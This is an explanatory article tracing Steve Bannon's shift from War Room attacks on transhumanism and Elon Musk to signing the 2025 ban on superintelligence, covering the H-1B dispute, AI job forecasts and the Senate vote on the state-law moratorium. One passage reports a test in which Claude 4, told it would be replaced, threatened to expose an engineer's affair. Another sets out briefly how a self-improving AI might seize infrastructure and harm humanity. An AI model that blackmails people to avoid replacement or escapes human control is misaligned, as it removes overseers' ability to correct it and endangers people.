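# How Steve Bannon went from attacking transhumanism to calling for a ban on superintelligent AI

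## War Room's attacks on transhumanism, Big Tech and Elon Musk, 2021 to January 2025

Stephen K. Bannon, born in 1953, is an American political strategist and broadcaster. He was chief strategist in Donald Trump's White House for seven months in 2017, until Trump fired him, and later became a leading voice in Trump's populist "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. In October 2019 he started War Room, a political show and podcast that he streams live for 22 hours a week. Since early 2021 he has used it to warn a large conservative audience about new technology, at first mainly under the heading of transhumanism. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI.

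Transhumanism is the aim of using technology to take people beyond the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in the 1950s for the hope that science would transform human beings. From the 1980s, writers such as the philosopher Max More linked it to specific technologies, including brain implants, genetic engineering and thinking machines. Many transhumanists look forward to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which people can no longer predict or control the advance of technology, usually AI that improves itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all intellectual tasks.

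These ideas often appear together, but a person can object to one without objecting to the others. A religious believer may think it sacrilege to put a chip in a healthy brain and have no view on whether a machine could wipe out humanity. An engineer who fears that outcome may want the chip as protection. Bannon came to the subject with religious objections like the believer's.

### "A religion of the technocratic elite"

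On 26 February 2021 Bannon told his viewers that "the technocratic elite" wants "eternal life" because its members are atheists and materialists. He uses "technocrats" to mean the experts, officials and technology executives who, he says, govern without consent. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative broadcasting, published the clips and quotations in *Steve Bannon's latest crackpot theory*.

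Bannon seems to reason that materialists expect nothing after death, so they try to build eternal life with gene editing, implants and machines. He seems to regard any movement that promises eternal life as a religion, whatever its followers call it. He predicted that transhumanism would end as communism had, as "the God that failed", because it had nothing to offer on the spirit or on true consciousness. He added that transhumanists do not care whether a person is a Tibetan Buddhist, a Muslim, an evangelical, a Catholic or a Hindu, and that Trump's voters were unknowingly funding the research.

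On 18 February Andrew Torba, chief executive of the social network Gab, said on the show that Silicon Valley's elites see themselves as a superior race and want to put chips in people's brains and wrists. He said that whoever controls the chips controls people's minds, and that everyone else becomes "digital serfs". Two days later he and Bannon urged listeners to leave the existing system and build a "Christian-centric economy", so their remedy at this stage was withdrawal rather than legislation. On 24 February Bannon promised to show how transhumanism connects with the claim that the coronavirus came out of experiments in a Wuhan laboratory. The two matters are separate, since a laboratory escape would not be evidence that anyone there had transhumanist aims.

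Bannon recommended *Homo Deus* to his audience as background reading. In the bestseller, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari considers what people might become if they overcame disease and death. Bannon called the book "absolutely brilliant". Media Matters objected that he treated transhumanism as a fait accompli, although Harari is careful not to predict that the book's visions will come true.

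The objection is about half right. Bannon did turn a historian's speculation into a settled account of what a whole class of people wants and is already doing ("These experiments are going on today"). But he expected transhumanism to fail as communism had, so he was not saying that it would work. He took these people's intention as settled, and the quotations contain very little evidence for it beyond his say-so.

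It is hard to judge from outside how much of this was theatre. Joe Allen, who has worked with Bannon on the subject longer than anyone, told Salon in *Summoning the demon* (2025) that Bannon does not literally mean that technology billionaires are the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but that he speaks much more literally when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit.

### Joe Allen and *Dark Aeon*

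Allen is War Room's transhumanism editor. The biographical note in Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* lists a master's from Boston University, where he applied evolution and the science of the mind to the study of religion, and a career as an arena rigger, hanging lights and sound equipment for touring concerts. In early 2021 Bannon read an article by Allen about transhumanists who hope to upload their souls to computers, invited him on the show and offered him a job the same day.

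Allen supplied the detail that Bannon's commentary lacked. In an interview on 12 April 2023 with the podcast Hearts of Oak, he distinguished technocracy from transhumanism, which Bannon tends to conflate. Technocracy is rule by experts through science and technology, and includes digital identity schemes and central bank digital currencies. Transhumanism concerns the individual, and Allen described it as a kind of spiritual quest, with AI as the god and the brain implant as a way of merging with it.

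Allen also qualified Bannon's picture of the elite. He said that of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, only Thiel had been an open transhumanist, and that even Thiel now called the movement a fad that had passed. Allen's case against the others rests mostly on their funding of longevity companies, brain implants and robots. That is better evidence than Bannon had offered, though people invest in medical technology for many other reasons. Allen was also fairer to Harari, pointing out that Harari repeatedly warns of "digital dictatorship" and is not a transhumanist in any meaningful sense.

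Allen often cited Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company. On The Federalist's radio hour in August 2023, he explained how the device works. A surgeon cuts a plug out of the skull and replaces it with a processor about the size of a coin, from which roughly a thousand hair-thin wires run into the brain. The wires pick up signals from nearby neurons. In the company's best-known demonstration, a monkey learned to play the video game Pong with a joystick, for sips of banana smoothie. Software matched its brain activity to its hand movements. The engineers then disconnected the joystick, and the monkey kept playing using only its brain activity.

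Two other companies, Synchron and Blackrock Neurotech, had by then put implants into human patients, including some who could neither move nor speak. Bannon therefore had some basis for saying in 2021 that experiments were going on, but those on humans were largely attempts to help paralysed people communicate again. Allen conceded that every technology he had written about has some upside, or nobody would have made it.

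Allen's book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, came out on 29 August 2023 under the War Room Books imprint, with a foreword by Bannon. Allen defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", in a passage that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes with approval. By that definition, the merger has already begun with billions of people using smartphones, and will continue as brains are wired to AI systems. The definition is far wider than any transhumanist's own. It gives the book its urgency by letting Allen treat a teenager with a phone and a patient with an electrode in the cortex as two stages of one process, but it also makes the thesis hard to test, because almost any use of a digital device counts as confirmation.

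The book's most important argument for what came later was that many on the right are mistaken to think of transhumanism as a project of globalists, leftists and secularists. Allen writes that nationalists, libertarians and religious fundamentalists have taken up the same technologies, and that cyborgs will "vote and spend just as readily as legacy humans". He applied the point to Musk, whom conservatives had come to admire for his attacks on "woke" politics. Allen said he appreciated the favours but gave more weight to Musk's long-term vision.

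Bannon had also attacked Musk on air with Allen. *Resist the Technocracy!*, an undated post from Salvo, a Christian magazine for which Allen writes, describes two such broadcasts, with Allen calling Musk a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hidden inside. According to Salvo's summary, Musk's programme includes a god-like AI that will threaten humanity and a brain chip that will protect people from it.

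On 15 October 2023 Humanity Plus, the main transhumanist association, hosted Allen in an online panel debate with More, the AI ethicist Nell Watson and Natasha Vita-More, who wrote the first *Transhumanist Manifesto* in 1983. In its announcement, Humanity Plus' *Philosophy*, the association called Allen Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". It answered him by arguing that transhumanism is humanitarian at its core and descends from the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. It also argued that technology is a tool people have always used to overcome their limits, and that a tool can be useful without anyone worshipping it.

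That directly addresses the charge of idolatry, but not Allen's other charge. More and his allies defend "morphological freedom", the right of each person to alter his or her own body. Allen had argued on Hearts of Oak that April that a technological system nobody can escape takes the choice away from everyone else, whatever its builders intend. The dispute depends on whether people can still refuse in practice, and the smartphone gives Allen some support. Few people were legally required to own one, but within fifteen years many jobs were hard to hold without one.

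Allen's book was War Room's main text on transhumanism, but in August 2023 he had little to propose about where the ethical lines should fall. He told The Federalist that he did not think he had answered the question well in the book, and that in a free America consumers would settle most of it by deciding what to adopt. He said they should ask who gains more from a technology, its users or its owners, and what it will look like in the long run, but he did not call for a ban.

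### AGI and human extinction on War Room, 2023 and 2024

Bannon himself began to warn about AGI in 2025, but he and Allen were already talking about the end of the world by April 2023.

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that would organise the 2025 superintelligence statement, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough. He wanted governments to shut down large AI training centres everywhere and be ready to enforce the shutdown with airstrikes.

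On Hearts of Oak, Allen distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from AGI, which did not yet exist, though he thought GPT-4 was a huge move towards it. He then gave a competent account of the extinction argument made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that a system that becomes intelligent enough may improve itself very quickly. If its goals do not include human survival, it could take control of infrastructure, weapons or biological laboratories, or of the people who run them, and destroy some or all of humankind. Allen thought the warning deserved a hearing, as the early warnings about the atom bomb had.

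Allen called killer AI "a diversion from the real dangers", by which he meant surveillance, propaganda, lost jobs and, above all, children growing up with a chatbot as teacher and confidant. He called this use of chatbots the most powerful brainwashing technology ever created. When the host raised a YouGov poll in which 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, Allen described the FLI letter and Yudkowsky's proposal but endorsed neither.

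Bannon sounded more frightened than his editor. Five days after that interview, on 17 April 2023, he played War Room viewers a clip from a *60 Minutes* report about AI. According to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon*, he said that "when the world ends," viewers should go back to that clip, and that anyone who was not scared out of their wits was not a sentient being. He compared the report to *Mein Kampf*, which he said people should have read and taken to heart in the 1920s. The comparison implies he thought that the builders of AI were announcing a catastrophe in advance and that nobody was taking them at their word. His alarm on one morning's show is too little evidence that he had a worked-out position.

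There is less dated evidence for 2024. In February, Allen appeared on Hearts of Oak's news review, *The Week According to Joe Allen*, which covered the OpenAI chief executive's attempt to raise trillions of dollars to reshape the chip industry and the company's new video generator, Sora. These stories concern the power of AI companies and the blurring of real and synthetic images, and neither bears directly on extinction. War Room may have returned to that subject often in 2024, but the evidence for continuity comes from 2023.

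Superintelligence and the names of its main proponents had come up on Bannon's show two and a half years before he signed anything, so his later change cannot be explained by his discovering the idea in 2025. But in 2023 the show treated extinction as one danger among many, and Allen ranked it below the everyday ones.

### The H-1B quarrel with Musk

The H-1B is a temporary US work visa for skilled foreign workers, many of them engineers and programmers. An employer must sponsor the worker, whose right to stay in the country depends on having a sponsor. Technology companies rely heavily on the visa. Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX hire through it, and Musk, who was born in South Africa, once held one himself.

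By late 2024 Musk was Trump's largest donor. He had spent roughly $270 million on the campaign, and Trump had picked him to help lead a drive to cut government spending. In late December 2024 Trump's anti-immigration supporters and his new allies from the technology industry began fighting over the visas on social media. Stein (2025), in *Steve Bannon derides Elon Musk, vowing to limit influence over Trump*, described the dispute as a bitter rift and said technology executives saw the visa programme as a lifeline for Silicon Valley. Musk posted on X, which he owns, that he would "go to war" on the issue.

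Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy argued that the visas let American companies recruit the best people in the world. Bannon answered that the visas are unfair to American workers, because companies use them to hire from abroad when they could find suitable people at home. He also called it imperialist for America to take the world's biggest brains, and asked what would then make their own countries better.

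Bannon went further in an interview with NPR's Steve Inskeep. Trump had suggested stapling a green card, which gives permanent residence, to every foreign graduate's diploma. Bannon wanted to staple an exit visa to it instead and give the graduate a month to leave. So a reform that stopped employers from abusing the H-1B would not have satisfied him. He called the whole system "gamed" and "corrupt" but gave no figures on wages or displaced workers.

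Trump sided with Musk. Confino (2025) pointed out in *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk’s political influence* that this was a reversal, since Trump had limited the visas in his first term. Although Bannon had lost the policy dispute, he declared victory, saying of Musk, "We blew him out of the water".

He made that claim to the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which published the interview on 8 January 2025. The Irish Times' *Steve Bannon condemns Elon Musk as ‘racist’ and ‘truly evil’* (2025) carried the main passages in English. Bannon said the whole immigration system "is gamed by the tech overlords". He said Musk's only aim was to become a trillionaire, and that Musk turned his wealth into power to protect his companies. Bannon said Musk should go back to South Africa, and he extended the attack to Thiel and the investor David Sacks, asking why white South Africans, "the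 most racist people on earth", had any say in American affairs. Musk has denied accusations of racism, and had written on X that week that racism of any kind is unacceptable.

In the same interview, Bannon predicted that he would have Musk "run out of here by inauguration day", 20 January. According to HuffPost's *Steve Bannon Vows To Take Down 'Racist' And 'Truly Evil' Elon Musk*, he added that Musk would not have a blue pass to the White House. Instead, Musk attended the inauguration in a place of honour and immediately went on to run the spending drive, the Department of Government Efficiency, from inside the administration.

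Bannon spoke to Inskeep on 17 January, three days before the ceremony. *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) gives a fuller and more mixed account of his position. He described two sets of oligarchs, the "lords of easy money" on Wall Street and the technology owners of Silicon Valley. Musk belonged to the second set, but Bannon credited him with backing Trump in the middle of 2024, taking on the federal bureaucracy, and bringing money and a social media platform to nationalist parties in Europe. He maintained that Musk had "very little power". Inskeep asked why someone with so little power was so dangerous, and Bannon did not give much of an answer. When Inskeep observed that Trump had agreed with the oligarchs on the visas, Bannon said, "Let's see how that plays out."

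Bannon described "a fundamental chasm" between himself and the men of Silicon Valley, who he said do not believe in the basic tenets of self-government. He called what they stood for techno-feudalism, an economy in which a few technology owners hold the power and everyone else depends on them. Under feudalism, peasants worked a lord's land, had no vote and could not easily leave. In Bannon's version, the lords own the platforms and the machines, and they use visas to get workers who cannot easily leave either. When Torba warned of "digital serfs" in February 2021, he meant people with chips in their brains. By January 2025, Bannon could make much the same accusation by pointing to payrolls and campaign donations instead of implants.

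Musk was the only opponent to whom all three of War Room's complaints applied, so Bannon did not have to argue that they belonged together. To listeners worried about wages, Musk was an employer who preferred foreign engineers. To those worried about oligarchs, he was the richest man in the world and was about to take office in the new government. Regular viewers also knew him for brain chips, humanoid robots and, since 2023, xAI, a company whose stated goal was AGI.

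Of the three, transhumanism mattered least in the quarrel itself, which was over jobs and power. Bannon mentioned neither AI nor implants in the NPR interview, and the English-language reports of the *Corriere* interview focus on visas, money and access to the White House. War Room had been calling Musk a danger to the human species for some time, but Bannon had still been willing to have him as an ally. "Before, because he put money in, I was prepared to tolerate it," he told *Corriere*.

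## Artificial general intelligence as a threat to jobs and to humanity, 2025

Within weeks of Trump's return to office, Bannon was talking about AGI himself instead of leaving the subject to Allen. On 8 February 2025, the date given in Harvard Law School's *Conservative and Republican Student Conference* (2025), he spoke to conservative students in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He also gave an interview to The Harvard Salient, a student publication that co-hosted the event.

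Bannon listed AGI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chip design, and said these industries were "accelerating and converging on a spot". He called that spot a singularity, by which he meant the point at which some people become "enhanced homo sapiens", not the runaway advance of AI. In February he still treated AGI as one of several technologies serving the transhumanist project he had attacked since 2021, and he feared that a new kind of human would displace the old one.

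He also explained how that might happen without anyone forcing it. He guessed that at least a third of the population would accept a brain chip or a "designer baby" if it improved their golf or got their children into Harvard. He also guessed that once a tenth of parents had done so, others would quickly follow, including Catholics, Muslims and Jews who objected on principle, because they would see their own children losing opportunities. This is a better argument than his older one about the atheism of technocrats because it doesn't depend on what the inventors believe, though it has no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control.

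When the interviewer asked whether the solution was political, cultural or religious, Bannon answered that "you're going to need some regulatory apparatus", but he did not describe it. Regulation was a new kind of remedy for War Room. In 2021 Bannon had urged listeners to withdraw into a Christian economy, and in 2023 Allen had been willing to leave most of the choices to consumers.

In the same interview, Bannon also predicted that AI would spare blue-collar jobs but eliminate entry-level administrative and technology jobs, the kind people traditionally have in their twenties. He said these jobs would be "gone very shortly".

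### Entry-level jobs

The prediction got little attention until 28 May, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar one. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. According to the article, AI companies would build agents, systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Employers would first stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally swap the remaining workers for software, and most of the public would notice only at that last stage.

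Bannon told the same reporters that nobody was taking into account how jobs for people under 30 "are going to be eviscerated", and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. He had been making the point since February, so he did not get it from Amodei, but Amodei gave him figures and spoke from inside the industry.

That day on War Room, Bannon warned of "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30". He acknowledged that AI might have "tremendous upside for man" and did not call for a ban, but said it had to be "reviewed, thought through" before it spun out of control.

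The forecast was awkward for a populist because graduates hold a disproportionate share of the threatened jobs. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes the activist Charlie Kirk as saying that people who work with their hands would probably be spared, and that the first victims would be white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic. Bannon, however, did not treat young office workers as political opponents. At Harvard he had described his student audience as mostly from "middle-class families with middle-class values", and he had just spent the winter accusing technology companies of using H-1B visas to give office jobs to foreigners. He saw AI as another way for the same employers to avoid hiring young Americans.

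David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the forecast. He wrote in a long post on X in August that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He reasoned that AI models need a person to supply context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat this until the result is useful. He concluded that workers should fear losing their jobs to someone who uses AI better, rather than to AI. As contrary evidence, Lichtenberg cited a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which showed layoffs up 140 percent in July, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". However, employers have reasons to blame AI for layoffs. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) attributes most of the technology layoffs blamed on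 AI to other causes, such as overhiring when interest rates were close to zero.

The same article gives a reason to think Sacks's description was already going out of date. Its author, who runs the technical side of a small AI company, writes that coding tools now do the work of whole teams of junior programmers there, and that the company hires developers only at the most senior levels. This is only one start-up, but it is the sort of hiring decision Bannon had in mind.

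Mass unemployment had not arrived by the second half of 2026. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted his finding with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had by then started "changing the narrative". In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks credited AI with many of the 172,000 jobs that the US economy added in May, about twice as many as economists had expected.

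National totals are a poor test of Bannon's narrower claim, though, because young people in entry-level office jobs are a small part of the workforce and a company can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs that year and already saw some evidence of "maybe like a slowdown in hiring", according to Blaze Media.

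That fits Bannon's view of which workers would feel the effects first, though one executive's impression is weak evidence. It does not fit Bannon's timing, because Hassabis was describing a possible slowdown nearly a year after Bannon said the jobs would be "gone very shortly". The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so it could still come true.

### The "four horsemen"

Bannon's existential argument, that AI might escape control and end or transform human life, was much less developed. In an episode of War Room from early summer 2025, quoted by Salon, he named Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said they themselves were calling this the "Big Bang" of artificial intelligence, and he expected the most radical transformation in human history. He said it was in the hands of "the most irresponsible people", who wanted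 eternal life, money and power, and that it "must be stopped".

Bannon thus asks his listeners to believe the executives about the size of the danger and to distrust them about everything else. That can be reasonable, since people often believe a confession from someone they otherwise distrust because confessing usually harms the speaker. The economist Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that these warnings harm the executives. He told Salon that many of the industry's warnings are effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and gives them status. Blaze Media makes a similar objection to Amodei's job forecast. An executive who says his product can replace most workers is also telling investors that his company could earn much of the money now spent on wages.

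The objection is a good reason to discount the executives' confidence, but not to dismiss what they say. Amodei also proposed taxing AI companies, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model, and admitted that the tax was not in his economic interest. Acemoglu, who does not sell AI models, once thought AGI might be attainable within 60 years and told Salon that it could now come sooner.

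Bannon did not explain how control would be lost, as Allen had in 2023 when he described a system improving itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. Bannon could have cited a test of Anthropic's new model, Claude 4, described in the same Axios article in which he commented on jobs. Testers gave the model emails suggesting that they would soon replace it, and others revealing that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. The setting was artificial and nobody was harmed, but the test bears more directly on the question of control than the executives' hopes of eternal life do.

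Sacks thought events had already refuted the idea. In his August post he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because they were based on the assumption that one model would improve itself rapidly and leave every competitor behind. He said the leading models instead had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, and that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He added that AI systems were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives.

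This argument works better against Bannon's fear of techno-feudalism than against his fear of runaway AI. If five American companies and many open models are competing, no single owner can easily dictate terms to everyone else. But several evenly matched companies can all be approaching a dangerous threshold, and competition gives each a reason not to slow down. No takeoff had happened by August 2025, but that was weak evidence about later, more capable systems.

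### The fight over state AI laws

While Bannon was warning about AGI, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause to bar enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Federal action that blocks or overrides state laws is called preemption. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws.

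Supporters said that developers could not cope with dozens of conflicting rulebooks and that a single national approach would help the United States beat China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects these arguments. Supporters also said Congress would use the ten years to write the national rules, but opponents saw no reason to expect that. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an opposition that mostly formed after the House had voted and included Bernie Sanders, unions, religious conservatives and Bannon. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the 940-page bill, admitted on 3 June that she had not known the clause was in it. Public opinion was on the opponents' side. In a Pew survey cited by Salon, 58 percent of American adults worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough,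 while 21 percent worried that it would go too far. Among Republicans, 56 percent worried that it would not go far enough.

The Senate changed the ban so that a state that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund. On 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the clause's most outspoken Republican critic, agreed to a compromise with its sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas. They cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including certain child safety laws. But the Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) explained that the new text would still block any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems. A law on how chatbots may talk to children burdens chatbots almost by definition, so a company could use this test to defeat the exemption. Bannon and his ally Mike Davis called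 it a "semi-truck sized" loophole in a statement that opponents of the deal circulated through the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

Davis, a lawyer who heads the Article III Project, a conservative group, had phoned Bannon at eight in the morning on 30 June and asked for the first hour of War Room. Bannon hesitated. He disliked the clause, but he thought Blackburn's deal had settled the matter, and he had other parts of the bill to press for. Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, reconstructs the next 20 hours from interviews with both men and with lobbyists on the other side.

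Davis and Bannon called the clause an "AI amnesty" and asked viewers to contact their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. After the first hour Bannon called Blackburn and promised her the audience's support if she withdrew from the deal. At about six that evening he announced on air that she had withdrawn, and she confirmed it two hours later. At nine she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the clause. Davis meanwhile urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of the dispute. Trump had reportedly approved the compromise, and the clause's supporters expected him to endorse it publicly at one in the morning, but he never did. At about four the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted against it.

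Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, and Jason Van Beek of FLI agreed. But the size of the vote exaggerates the two men's influence, because most Republicans changed sides only after their side had lost. The amendment needed 51 votes. It could count on most or all of the 47 Democrats, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the clause. Hawley had vowed on Bannon's show the previous week to get it out of the bill, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The other two votes came from Blackburn and Susan Collins, a moderate from Maine who was unlikely to take instructions from War Room.

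Bannon's claim to have decided the result therefore depends mainly on whether he persuaded Blackburn to abandon the deal, which her office disputed. She was also under pressure from many others. Thirty-seven state attorneys general and 17 governors had written to Senate leaders against the clause, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits a coalition that included state legislators, churches, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. Bannon probably made it easier for a Republican to defy the party's leaders that day, but it seems much less likely that he could have won without the others.

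Bannon's warnings about AGI and mass unemployment played little part in the vote. Davis complained about stolen copyrights, harm to children and censorship of conservatives, and Bannon about a threat to rural internet funding. A senator could accept all of these complaints without believing in AGI or mass unemployment. Bannon nevertheless called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution. He told Nguyen that he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people": Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. He later added Hassabis.

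### China and the White House dinner

Sacks's main reason for opposing limits on AI was China. On 23 July, when the administration published a plan to speed up AI development and loosen federal and state rules, he said that losing the race would have "unthinkable" consequences (Goldman 2025, *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*). He repeated the warning in January 2026, telling an interviewer that too much "pessimism" could make America lose (Bove 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

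Bannon had addressed the point at Harvard in February, before Sacks made it publicly in these terms. He said the "oligarchs" were using Chinese competition to demand $500 billion of government money and protection from antitrust law, and he called the country's dependence on them a "Faustian bargain". In June he said of Sacks and his podcast co-hosts, "It's all about you, not the country", according to Semafor's *Musk’s administration allies become targets*. He may be right that the companies exploit the fear of China, but the fear could still be justified, and in these remarks he did not say what would happen if America slowed down and China did not. He came close to conceding the difficulty when he told the students that the country was in "a horrible situation".

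On Thursday 4 September Trump gave a dinner at the White House for technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Tim Cook of Apple and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. "That was not a good day, Mr. President," Bannon said on War Room that Saturday. Raw Story (2025) quotes him as blaming the people around Trump for seating the president with "50 demons". Bannon's audience is made up of Trump's supporters, and blaming bad advisers let him condemn the dinner while limiting his criticism of Trump.

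Bannon complained that corporate and government power were merging, and he wanted to break up Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Breaking them up would address his objection to a few owners holding too much power, but it would do little about runaway AI, since the smaller companies could all keep trying to build AGI.

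## The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, less than seven weeks after the White House dinner, Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would apply to every AI company. The prohibition would not be lifted until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

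FLI gives reasons for the demand only in a short preamble. There it says that many AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and it lists concerns ranging from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom to threats to national security and human extinction.

### What the demand leaves open

The signatories do not say who would enforce the prohibition, whether it would apply worldwide, or where ordinary AI development ends and work on superintelligence begins. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". FLI's launch press release, which now carries a later date (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), has "most" instead of "essentially all". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on most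 tasks but did very badly on a few would count as superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

The exact line matters because developers improve general-purpose models step by step and can't be sure beforehand what the next one will be able to do. If a regulator waited until a model outperformed everyone, the prohibition would already have failed. The regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

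Two of the signatories disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Another scientist who signed described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Each reading has some basis in the statement, which uses the word "prohibition" but sets conditions under which development could eventually go ahead.

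It is also unclear how anyone would measure scientific consensus. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Both can be true, since an expert may think the danger serious but distant. Neither finding would be enough to lift the prohibition, because the signatories want scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe.

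FLI released a US poll alongside the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that FLI is a donor to its publisher, reports that 30 percent of American adults thought developers should never build superhuman AI. Another 34 percent thought they should do so only after confirming that it could be made safe and controlled, and 5 percent favoured unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people who reject unregulated development, or have no opinion about it, do not necessarily object to a race. The poll is decent evidence that public buy-in was missing in the United States, but the signatories did not define what level of support would count as "strong" or specify whether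 citizens of other countries would have a say.

### The 2023 letter

FLI's 2023 letter was more precise than the 2025 statement. It asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, so an outsider could tell, at least roughly, whether a company had complied. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. More than 33,000 people signed, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, but none of the major companies complied. Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Tegmark still thought the letter was a success, because it had made alarm about AI respectable and politicians had begun to act on that alarm.

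The 2025 demand is tougher and narrower. It has no end date, but it leaves companies free to build and improve AI that falls short of superintelligence. That probably made signing easier for people who want AI to help cure diseases. It also made the demand harder to test, since nobody can say at what point a company would have broken the prohibition.

### Signatories and reception

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on 22 October. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reported more than 15,000 that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. Later totals conflict. FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures in June 2026, but the statement's own site showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

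The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for research that led to modern AI. Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster, also signed, as did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and researchers working at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

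Two of the signatories are surprising given what Bannon and others had said earlier. Bannon had used Harari's *Homo Deus* in 2021 as a guide to what the technocrats wanted, but Harari signed and called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Acemoglu also signed, although he had told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing. His support for limits on what the executives build evidently did not depend on trusting their forecasts.

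Altman, Amodei, Sacks and Musk did not sign. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. He thought they were stuck in a race that none of them could leave on their own, and he hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government intervened.

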